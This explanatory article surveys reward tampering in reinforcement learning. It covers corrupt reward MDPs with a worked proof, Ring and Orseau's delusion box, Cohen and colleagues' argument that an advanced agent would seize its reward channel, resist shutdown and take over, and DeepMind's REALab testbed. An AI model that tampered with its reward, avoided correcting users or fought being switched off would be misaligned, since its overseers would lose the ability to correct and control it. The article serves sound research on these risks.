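# Reward tampering: why an agent may interfere with its own reward channel, and how to discourage it

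## What a reward channel is and what counts as tampering with it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The program is called the agent, the world it acts in is the environment, and the score is the reward. Nobody tells the agent which actions are correct, so it tries some, receives a reward after each, and shifts towards the behaviour that led to higher rewards. Reward tampering happens when the agent's actions change the machinery that produces the reward, so that the reward goes up without the agent doing the task. AI safety researchers have studied the problem for well over a decade. For most of that time they treated it as a concern about future systems, because few learning programs could reach the machinery that produced their reward.

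### The standard model of a learning agent

Engineers usually describe such a learner with a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP by five components: a set of states (the situations the world can be in), a set of actions, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function $R$ that returns one number for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

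The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, a mapping from states to actions. Learning means improving the policy, and the yardstick is the return, which adds up all rewards from now on and shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for $10 \times 0.9^3$, or about 7.3. With $\gamma = 0$, it counts for nothing, and the agent considers only the immediate reward. Because the world is partly random, the agent can only aim for a high return on average. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the goal as a policy that maximises the expected discounted return.

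The agent can find such a policy only by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. This is called exploration, and the agent must balance it against repeating actions that have brought high reward so far. Exploration is also how an agent finds ways of getting reward, good and bad, that its designers never thought of.

In an MDP, the reward function is part of the problem's definition, like the rules of chess, so no action can change it. But in a real machine, somebody has to build the mechanism that computes the reward, and that mechanism has a physical location.

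### From the state of the world to the number

An agent's reward channel is everything between the state of the world and the number the agent learns from. For a robot that learns to keep a house clean, a camera might turn the state of the floor into an image, and a program, the implemented reward function, might turn the image into a number, such as minus one for every dirty patch. A cable or a few bytes of memory carry the number to the learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy. Often the channel also includes a person who rates the robot's work or corrects the program when its scores are wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists much the same parts under the name "reward process": the implemented reward function, the mechanism that collects sensory data for it, and sometimes a way for the user to update it.

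Every link can fail, and a robot with enough freedom of movement can make each of them fail. It can cover the camera, overwrite the program, write a larger number into the memory where the result is stored, or mislead the person. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already named several of these weak points, including bugs in the evaluating program, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked transmission line. It also described another house robot, which finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. The robot doesn't need to understand electronics to exploit this. After it wanders into the shower once and receives its highest reward so far, ordinary learning can lead it to keep going back.

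So there are two rewards where the MDP has one. The true reward is the score the agent deserves on the intended task, whether or not it ever sees that score. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. In the shower, the observed reward is at its maximum but the true reward is low, since the house is still dirty. This is a worse problem than a noisy sensor, because random errors average out over many trials and most learning methods cope with them. The shower always makes the observed reward too high, so more data of the same kind only strengthens the mistake.

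The difference is easy to miss because the word "reward" has two meanings. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a simulated world built for studying tampering, distinguishes reward as evaluation, which measures how well a policy does the intended task, from reward as feedback, which trains the policy. In a video game or simulator, one number usually serves as both. Outside the simulator, the designers may have no efficient way to compute the evaluation, and the feedback comes from a physical process in the same world as the agent, which the agent may be able to reach.

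### Secure feedback, accurate feedback and the boat race

The standard model makes two assumptions about the reward signal, which Kumar and colleagues call secure feedback and accurate feedback. Feedback is secure if the agent cannot influence the signal in transit, so that the observed reward always matches the true one. Feedback is accurate if the signal the designer supplies fairly describes what the designer wants. Reward tampering violates the assumption of secure feedback, while reward gaming violates that of accurate feedback, because the agent scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward function without changing it. The term "reward hacking" covers both tampering and gaming.

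OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of gaming, in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit each one just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

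DeepMind (2020) explains the boat as reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping means rewarding the agent for steps on the way to a goal, because a reward that comes only at the finish is hard to learn from. Some shaping schemes are safe. If the designer assigns a value to every position on the course and rewards only the change in value, a loop back to the start gives zero total reward (ignoring discounting). Rewarding the boat for hitting targets doesn't guarantee this, and here it made going in circles the best policy available.

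The score counter worked correctly throughout, giving the boat the points that the game's rules assigned to each target it hit. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug, mentioned by Everitt and colleagues in their 2021 paper, that lets a player make the game execute arbitrary code by performing a particular sequence of moves. A hypothetical agent that learned this sequence could set its score to any value without playing. That would be tampering, because the counter would no longer record points earned under the game's rules.

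Gaming and tampering need different fixes. The designers of the boat race could have fixed the problem with a better reward function that rewarded finishing. But no reward function, however well written, helps against an agent that can overwrite it. Kumar and colleagues describe an AI that could do both. It manages an economy and is rewarded according to indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. Any such list will leave out things that people care about, and the AI may game the reward by sacrificing them. Even if the list were perfect, the AI might tamper with the reward by influencing how the statistics office conducts its surveys, so that reported unemployment falls but actual unemployment does not.

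The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues used "corruption" for every gap between true and observed reward, and their examples included both the boat race and the robot in the shower. By 2021 Everitt and colleagues had narrowed the subject to tampering and set gaming aside.

### Altering the reward function and altering its input

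That later paper classifies tampering by what the agent alters. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, or the process by which people train and update that rule. The Super Mario exploit is one example. Another is a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update containing a reward function that always returns the maximum.

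Many writers call this wireheading. The term comes from science fiction, where a wirehead is a person with a wire into the pleasure centres of the brain. There is a precedent in neuroscience, in the experiments that Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. The discovery was partly accidental. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of James Olds (2024), he was pressing a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in the brain of a rat as it walked about an open field, and he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock. The researchers soon built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current itself. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that the rat worked for the current energetically and persistently.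 According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of later research, rats will pursue such stimulation in preference to food and water.

Food normally activates a rat's reward circuits through taste and smell. The electrode bypasses those stages and delivers the signal near the end of the pathway, so the signal no longer carries information about food. The parallel with machines is limited because the experimenters implanted the electrode and the rat only used it. The experiments support the claim that an animal with ordinary learning abilities will keep using a shortcut once it has one, but they are not evidence that it would create one.

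The other kind of tampering leaves the reward function intact but feeds it false information. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. One of their examples is a self-driving car that stops driving after it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. They also include people's use of virtual reality headsets to partly fool their own sense of being somewhere interesting. In another example, an agent is rewarded for the number of diamonds its camera shows, so it in effect tapes little pictures of diamonds to the lens. If the agent also steers by that camera, it has a reason not to do this, because the pictures block its view, but that reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

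The division makes no difference to the learning algorithm. Kumar and colleagues point out that altering a function is the same as altering its output at every step, if the resulting numbers are the same. But the division matters a good deal to a designer, because a remedy that protects the program may do nothing to protect the sensor.

### When a person is part of the channel

A person who gives ratings is harder to isolate from the agent than a camera or a program, especially when the agent's job is to deal with that person. Kumar and colleagues use the example of an automated personal assistant that learns from its user, either by asking how satisfied the user is or by watching what the user would do. Anything the assistant does may affect how the user answers next time. If it steers the user towards addictive games and the user comes to depend on them, the user's preferences become easier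 to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up. The assistant might get a similar result by persuading the user that the services it can easily automate are the important ones, or that a source critical of the assistant can't be trusted.

The user honestly reports being satisfied here, but the agent has changed what the user likes. Kumar and colleagues count this as tampering because they define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. That definition fits the intuition well, but nobody can observe those preferences directly, and a good deal of harmless behaviour also changes what people like, such as introducing a friend to opera.

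Kumar and colleagues collected mixed evidence in 2020 on how far software shifts people in this way. Experiments had shown that recommendations can noticeably change how much people say they enjoy films and jokes. But most of the large studies of political polarisation found only mild effects of recommendation algorithms, some of them in the opposite direction. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that tampering was already happening if, as has been suggested, social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes", and if the algorithms' task is to offer useful content.

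### Why the definition stays hard

As in the opera example, whether something is tampering depends on which parts of the world count as the channel and how they were supposed to work, and an MDP specifies neither. Everitt and colleagues therefore include the designer's expectations in the definition. The designer assumes that certain conditions will hold, under which the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one, and the agent tampers when it influences the function by making some of those conditions fail. For sensors, they use an intended range of variation. A robot can turn its head and change what its camera shows without tampering. If it holds a photograph in front of the camera, the camera still accurately records what is in front of it, but the image no longer gives the reward function any information about the floor.

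Under conditions of this sort, an agent can tamper with its reward channel by avoiding its user. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that starts out with a faulty reward function, which a user will correct if the agent passes by. An agent that takes a detour around the user breaks the condition on which the correction depends, even though it has touched nothing. This approach requires somebody to write the conditions down beforehand, and people are bad at listing what they take for granted. In practice, it can also be unclear whether an action counts as tampering. Kumar and colleagues mention an assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen, which is surely part of its job, but which also makes some questions in the satisfaction survey easier to overlook.

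Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell an agent that "actively" tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback mechanism in working order. In their simulated world, they can measure the gap between the value someone wrote into the channel and the value that comes out, but they cannot tell from the gap what caused it. An agent may knock into the mechanism during random exploration, or the mechanism may drift on its own. The gap may also be harmless, if it affects only feedback the agent does not need for learning the task. They advise looking at the size of the gap together with the agent's performance on the true task, and comparing both with those of a baseline agent.

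## Why maximising observed reward can favour tampering

The standard MDP has only one reward, so it cannot describe an agent that receives high reward for bad behaviour. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues introduced the corrupt reward MDP, which separates the true reward from the reward the agent observes. This let them work out how badly an agent can perform when it sees only the observed reward.

### The corrupt reward MDP

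A corrupt reward MDP keeps the usual states, actions and transition function, and limits rewards to a finite set of values between 0 and 1. It then separates two functions that an ordinary MDP runs together. The true reward function, written $\dot R$, gives the reward that each state deserves. The corruption function, written $C$, turns this true reward into the number the agent sees, by a rule $C_s$ that may be different in every state $s$. The observed reward is therefore

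$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Where the channel works properly, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. The model represents a hijacked channel as a set of states in which $C_s$ alters the reward, and the agent tampers by steering into those states.

Here is the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, with some invented numbers:

| Place | True reward | What the corruption rule does | Observed reward |
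|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | leaves it unchanged | 0.8 |
| Hall | 0.5 | leaves it unchanged | 0.5 |
| Shower | 0 | turns any value into 1 | 1 |

Over 100 steps in the shower, the robot observes a total reward of 100 but earns a true reward of 0. It could have earned 80 in the kitchen, so its regret is 80. Everitt and colleagues define regret as how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for an agent that knows from the start which world it is in. The robot knows at most a class of worlds it might be in, so they judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it has in any world of that class.

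The robot can't correct for the fault as it could for a scale that always reads two kilos too high. In the shower it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is, so it can't tell from the observation whether the true reward is 0 or 1. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward always stays close to the true one, which would have made the problem much easier, but they rejected the assumption because all their examples violate it, including the shower and the boat race.

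### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the agent knows nothing about how its channel might fail, so any true reward function may go with any corruption function. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy there is. For a class of worlds $\mathcal M$, any policy $\pi$ and any number of steps $t$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\check\pi}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi, t)$$

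The proof requires the possible rewards to be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so that whenever $r$ is a possible reward, $1-r$ is too.

1. Take any world $\mu$, with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption function $C$. Build a mirror world $\mu^-$ in which every true reward is reversed, $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$, and in which the corruption function undoes the reversal before it does anything else, $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. Both worlds belong to the class, since the class contains all such functions.
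2. The observed reward in the mirror world is $C^-_s(1 - \dot R(s)) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, exactly as in the original. A policy can react only to what it observes, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. In any state, the two true rewards add up to 1. If the policy collects a total true reward of $G$ on average in $\mu$ over $t$ steps, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world.
4. Let $M$ be the largest total that any policy could collect in $\mu$, and $m$ the smallest. The best total in the mirror world is $t - m$, because the policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best there.
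5. The policy's regret is $M - G$ in $\mu$ and $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M - m$ whatever the policy does, so one of them is at least $\tfrac12(M - m)$.
6. Choose $\mu$ to be the world where $M - m$ is largest. That difference is also the largest regret that any policy can suffer anywhere in the class, which gives the theorem.

In the mirror image of the robot's house, the kitchen's true reward is 0.2 but its observed reward is 0.8, while the shower's true and observed rewards are both 1. A robot that stays in the shower for 100 steps has a regret of 80 in the original house and 0 in the mirror image. One that stays in the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the original and 80 in the mirror image. A robot that divides its time equally between the two rooms has a regret of 40 in each house, and no robot can have a regret below 40 in both. More data would not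 help, because the two houses always produce the same data.

Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising. If every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Most designers know more than that about their own machine, but the theorem shows that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the reward signal. The theorem holds for every policy, whatever the agent's goal, because the proof relies only on a policy acting the same way when it observes the same things.

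### Why an agent that distrusts its reward can still fail

Everitt and colleagues next made several assumptions that favour the agent. The designers have made certain states safe from corruption, such as the lab where they built the agent. The remaining states are risky, and at most a fixed number $q$ of them are corrupt. The agent can travel from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High true rewards are also common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least nine in ten have 1/10 or more, and so on.

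They then considered two Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each world they might be in and update it as they make observations. One maximises expected observed reward, like an ordinary reinforcement learner. The other, the CR agent (for "corrupt reward"), maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. The CR agent seems like a sensible answer to the whole problem, because it will stay out of the shower if it concludes that the shower is probably faulty.

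Their Theorem 16 shows that it isn't reliable. If there are $n$ risky states and $n \geq q \geq 2$, some class of worlds meets all of these assumptions and still gives both agents a long-run worst-case regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

Suppose five risky rooms show observed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. The CR agent visits them all and settles in the one its beliefs favour, say the room showing 1.0. In another possible world with the same readings, that room has a true reward of 0.2 and the room showing 0.2 has a true reward of 1.0. Only two rooms are corrupt, so the assumption still holds. The agent sees the same readings, settles in the same room, and earns 0.2 per step when it could have earned 1.0. A more suspicious agent might treat a perfect score as a sign of a fault and choose the room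 showing 0.8, but that room could also be corrupt and have a low true reward. An agent suspicious enough to choose the room showing 0.2 does badly if no room is corrupt.

This worst-case result shows only that such worlds exist. (For the CR agent, the proof also requires beliefs that end up favouring one room over all the others, as nearly all possible beliefs do in the cases of interest.) An agent whose initial beliefs happened to match the real pattern of faults could do well, but an agent cannot learn such beliefs from its reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, this is because an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out a state's reward only by being in that state, so if a shower reports 1, no report from another state can contradict it. Decoupled learning removes this limitation by also giving the agent feedback about states it is not in. Quantilisation, which makes the agent choose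 partly at random among promising options, reduces the damage when corrupt states are rare.

### The delusion box

In a corrupt reward MDP, the faulty states already exist for the agent to find. An earlier thought experiment, in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), lets the agent write the corruption function itself. It places a device called the delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a small program. The box applies the program to whatever the world sends, and the agent observes the result. The initial program passes everything through unchanged.

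Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use such a box. They modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can produce, and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it, but researchers can use it to study how an agent with unlimited intelligence would behave. Any bad behaviour must then come from what the agent is trying to maximise.

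The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth more than $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent could count on full reward in every world that has no box. Comparing the two, the agent will use the box by the time

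$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 for honest work will therefore switch by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and an agent that gets 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91 percent sure. A higher reward for honest work can delay the switch, but only the maximum reward can prevent it.

A goal-seeking agent tries to reach its goal as soon as possible. Ring and Orseau's version receives no reward, but it can still have reason to tamper because it recognises success by its observations. It programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success, if this is quicker than reaching the goal in the world. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, programs the box to show it something trivially predictable. Both agents blind themselves to the world by replacing their observations,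 whereas the reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and still see everything else.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone. It aims to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it would learn nothing from the box, which would only return what the agent had put in. Ring and Orseau concluded that this might be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. That is hard to accept as practical advice, because an agent that only seeks knowledge has no particular reason to do useful tasks such as cleaning the house.

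Ring and Orseau then made the agent mortal by storing its code in the world, where other things could alter it. In a simplified case, the code either remains intact or turns into a "simpleton" that receives zero reward from then on. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its code survives, so it only has to protect its code. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and they mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways to get one.

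Ring and Orseau present all this as "statements" and "arguments", not theorems, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to be nearly certain that the box exists. The reference entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with arguing earlier that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel, and it attributes this to a utility function that depends only on the agent's inputs. That suggests computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this, while granting that it requires an accurate model. It argues that an agent with a bad model has more urgent problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

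### Testing for the incentive with a causal diagram

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues used a graphical test, since working through the cases one agent at a time is slow and makes it easy to miss a route to the reward. In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing may influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Tampering is an instrumental goal, a means of obtaining reward, if the agent can tamper and doing so would raise its observed reward. Both conditions require influence to flow along the arrows, so altering part of the channel can be a means to reward only if that part lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

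Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about, and the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Write $A_1$ for the agent's action, $S_2$ for the layout of the grid afterwards, $\Theta_2$ for the reward program in force at that moment, and $R_2$ for the observed reward. If the program is out of reach, the arrows are

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

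The program affects the reward, but no path leads from the action to the program, so the agent can't increase its reward by tampering with it. If the agent can rewrite the program, the diagram gains an arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$, which opens the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The agent might then get more reward for leaving the diamonds where they are.

When every path from an object to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the object is to make it more informative. So a robot gains nothing by taping pictures to a camera that it uses only for steering. If the reward function also uses the camera, a second path bypasses the robot's decisions, and the pictures may increase the robot's reward.

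The test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow in the diagram means only that an influence is possible. If a robot can jolt the computer that calculates its reward, the diagram will include an arrow for this, but the jolt may do nothing or lower the score. Ruling out an incentive is also reliable only if the diagram includes every possible influence. A designer who forgets that the robot can reach a cable will leave out the arrow and find no incentive. And an incentive matters only if the agent can act on it, which this kind of diagram doesn't show.

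### The argument that advanced agents would act on the incentive

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", that under six assumptions a capable agent would find the incentive to tamper with its reward and act on it, with disastrous results. Cohen explained the assumptions in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

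The thought experiment gives the designers an impossible tool, a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. Two models fit everything the agent has experienced. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera sees. These numbers have always matched, so past data doesn't favour either model. But the agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It would receive the number on the paper as reward, and an agent that maximises reward would then have no further interest in how good the world is.

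The agent must first form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and Cohen assumes that it does so at least as well as a person. He supports this with the example of a series of unfamiliar video games, each played 50 times, in which no player could do well without quickly guessing what earns points. The example is convincing for agents that must work out new tasks as they go, but less so for narrow tasks. Cohen accepts that a policy could do some of those well without such reasoning.

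Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain, a test isn't worthwhile, but over a long future it usually is. He doesn't think this assumption must hold, and he has designed an agent that violates it. But he claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce rational planners unless someone deliberately avoids it.

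The most important assumption is that the agent doesn't consider the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a proximal model involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates the game, so the program would never test the proximal model. But an agent that works in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. The interviewers suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent to ignore those rewards. Cohen replied that the agent could then believe that reward is whatever the camera sees except when someone has pressed the "ignore" button. That belief is slightly more complicated, and he would like to see research on whether designers could complicate it enough for the agent to discard it.

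The argument also requires that the agent give up little by experimenting. This is generally true for an agent with many possible actions and a long future in which to use the result. But for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, a test takes up a large part of the time that matters, and Cohen says that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave in the way he fears.

These four assumptions yield an agent that wants control of its reward channel. To argue that this leads to disaster, Cohen also assumes that a rich enough set of actions probably includes some way of taking over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents at any game it is possible to win. The interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't just seal the room and hold up its piece of paper, or overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward. He answered that people would notice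 and switch it off, so neither plan gives the maximum reward for long unless the agent also stops people from interfering. An agent with no sense of "enough" would keep using energy to cut its chance of a future interruption from one in a million to one in ten million, and people need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen thinks other AI systems would make poor guards because the agent could offer them maximum reward too.

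In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen is more careful in one respect in the interview, where he describes the argument as moving the uncertainty about the future into the assumptions. The assumptions about takeover look the weakest to an outsider, and Cohen agreed when an interviewer pointed out that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. But tampering doesn't depend on a takeover. An agent that meets only the first four assumptions still has a reason to control its reward channel, even if it only waits for a chance to do so unnoticed.

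### Whether a trained agent pursues reward at all

Everything so far treats the agent as something that chooses its actions in order to get reward. The interviewers on Hear This Idea confronted Cohen with an objection to this, which Alex Turner had published in 2022 under the title "Reward is not the optimization target". It concerns what reward does inside a common family of learning methods, known as policy gradient methods. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The agent acts for a while, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters roughly in proportion to

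$$G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the return that followed action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the rest is the direction of change that makes this action more likely in this state. Reward appears in the formula as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever went on in the network before a good result, and the network needn't contain any notion of reward for this to work.

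Suppose a cleaning robot has only ever been rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. Training has strengthened the parts of its network that it uses to recognise rubbish and carry it away. Later the robot discovers that a button in the next room triggers the reward. If it pressed the button, the algorithm would make it more likely to do so again, but the robot has no reason to press it the first time, because its choices come from habits and aims to do with rubbish. It may even have a reason to keep away, if it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that neglects the rubbish. One of the interviewers compared this to a breeder who keeps the best dog from each litter of ten. The dogs get better at the task without having to learn that anyone is selecting them.

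Cohen replied that an agent that faces one new video game after another must treat something it observes, presumably the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. Whatever this observation is called, it acts as reward in his argument, and the agent can interfere with it. He also doubts that a system could obtain far more reward than any human without trying to. He would describe an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as one that believes reward comes from winning at chess. He thinks the agent would need an enormous built-in bias to keep that belief when a rival explanation fits all the evidence.

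Translated this way, much of the disagreement is about Cohen's assumption about the proximal model. The assumption fails for Turner's robot because training has firmly fixed its goals on rubbish. Neither side shows how often this happens. A network trained on a single task has little reason to represent reward itself, but it has much more if it is trained on hundreds of different tasks that have only a score in common. A network first trained on large amounts of human writing has already learned a good deal about scores and tests, so later training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Researchers now study this question in language models by experiment.

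Whether an agent pursues reward also depends on its learning algorithm. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to Turner the view that the conditions for reward to become the target are too narrow to apply to future, more powerful systems. It attributes the opposite view to the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest examples supporting Gwern's view are agents that predict the reward of each possible plan and carry out the best one, such as AIXI and both of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learners. The program that selects these agents' actions pursues reward by design, so the pursuit doesn't depend on what training instils. If such an agent predicts observed reward correctly and can interfere with its reward channel, the delusion-box argument applies to it directly.

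Everitt and colleagues note that a simpler learner, tabular Q-learning, converges in simple settings to the behaviour of their agent that maximises observed reward. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and needs no model of where reward comes from. But convergence is guaranteed only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which a robot in a real house could not do without damaging something. If the robot never tries the shower, for example, it will not correct an estimate of the shower's return that is too low.

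Turner's objection is weakest for an agent that has already tampered by accident. A cleaning robot that falls against the reward button during exploration can develop a habit of pressing it, even if its network has no representation of reward. For agents trained this way, the risk of tampering therefore depends heavily on how easily random behaviour reaches the reward channel, and on how much the agent has practised the intended task by then.

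## How REALab stores reward in objects the agent can move

Experiments can partly answer whether trained agents interfere with their reward channel, but most simulators make such experiments impossible. The program that runs a video game also computes the score and passes it directly to the learning algorithm. Barring bugs, nothing the player does in the game can alter that code. An agent trained there can game its reward but can't tamper with it, so the absence of tampering isn't evidence that the agent wouldn't tamper if it could. Kumar and colleagues built REALab at DeepMind to make these experiments possible by putting the reward inside the simulated world.

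They also wanted to test agents before they became dangerous. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that tampering depends on both what a system can do and what its training rewards. A weak agent may leave its reward channel alone only because it can't reach it, and a more capable agent trained the same way might tamper. In REALab, tampering takes no more skill than pushing a block, so even a weak agent can show whether its training encourages tampering.

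### The parts of the platform

REALab is a three-dimensional world with simulated physics. The agent has a first-person view from an avatar that can walk and can push, carry or throw objects. The tasks resemble those in DMLab-30, an older DeepMind collection, and mostly involve gathering apples before time runs out.

An ordinary simulator returns the agent's new view of the world and its reward after every step. In REALab, the agent gets feedback on how well it is doing only through physical objects called registers. A register in a computer's processor is a small slot that holds a number. A REALab register stores its number in a physical property of an object, such as its position, so the agent can change the number by bumping into the object and moving it.

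A feedback provider writes the numbers. It stands in for the person or program that would judge a real machine's work, and in the experiments it is a piece of code. It gets the information it needs about the room from meters. If it rewards the agent for collecting apples, for example, it needs a meter that detects when the agent has collected one. Only the feedback provider can read the meters. If the agent could read them too, it could learn directly from them and bypass the registers, which would restore the secure reward channel that the platform was built to exclude.

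Kumar and colleagues also divide the researcher's job into two roles. The environment designer creates the world, including its task, registers and meters, and defines the true reward used to compare agents. The agent designer chooses the learning algorithm and the feedback function, which is the rule the provider uses to decide what to write. In most benchmarks, the environment fixes the reward and researchers compete only on the algorithm. REALab lets the agent designer choose the feedback function because several proposed remedies for tampering change what the supervisor is asked to give. But the agent designer is not allowed to train directly on the true reward.

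### The corrupt feedback MDP

The mathematical counterpart of REALab is the corrupt feedback MDP, or CFMDP. It extends the corrupt reward MDP from rewards to any kind of feedback. The definition is a list of nine things:

$$\mu = (\mathcal S, \mathcal A, \mathcal D, \mathcal K, p, f, r, \gamma, c)$$

Five of these are the parts of an ordinary MDP, with $f$ as the transition function, and $p$ gives the probability of each starting state. The other three are $\mathcal K$, the set of queries the agent can put to its supervisor, $\mathcal D$, the set of possible answers, and $c$, the corruption function. The list describes the world, so it leaves out the feedback function $\delta$, which the agent designer supplies.

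One step of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent observes the state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
2. The supervisor answers with the true feedback, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The action changes the world, and the next state $S_{t+1}$ follows from $f$.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback, $\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$, and learns from it.

The agent can influence its feedback at the last step because the corruption function $c$ depends on the state after the action, $S_{t+1}$, whereas the supervisor's answer depends on the state before it. If the agent shoves a register, the register is displaced in $S_{t+1}$, and $c$ returns the wrong number.

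In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action the agent takes and the answer is its reward, so $K_t = A_t$ and $\delta = r$. For an agent that learns by imitation, the answer is the action an expert would have taken. An agent may also learn from approval, where a supervisor judges an action with its long-term effects already taken into account. The definition also allows the query to differ from the action taken, and decoupled agents ask about one action while taking another.

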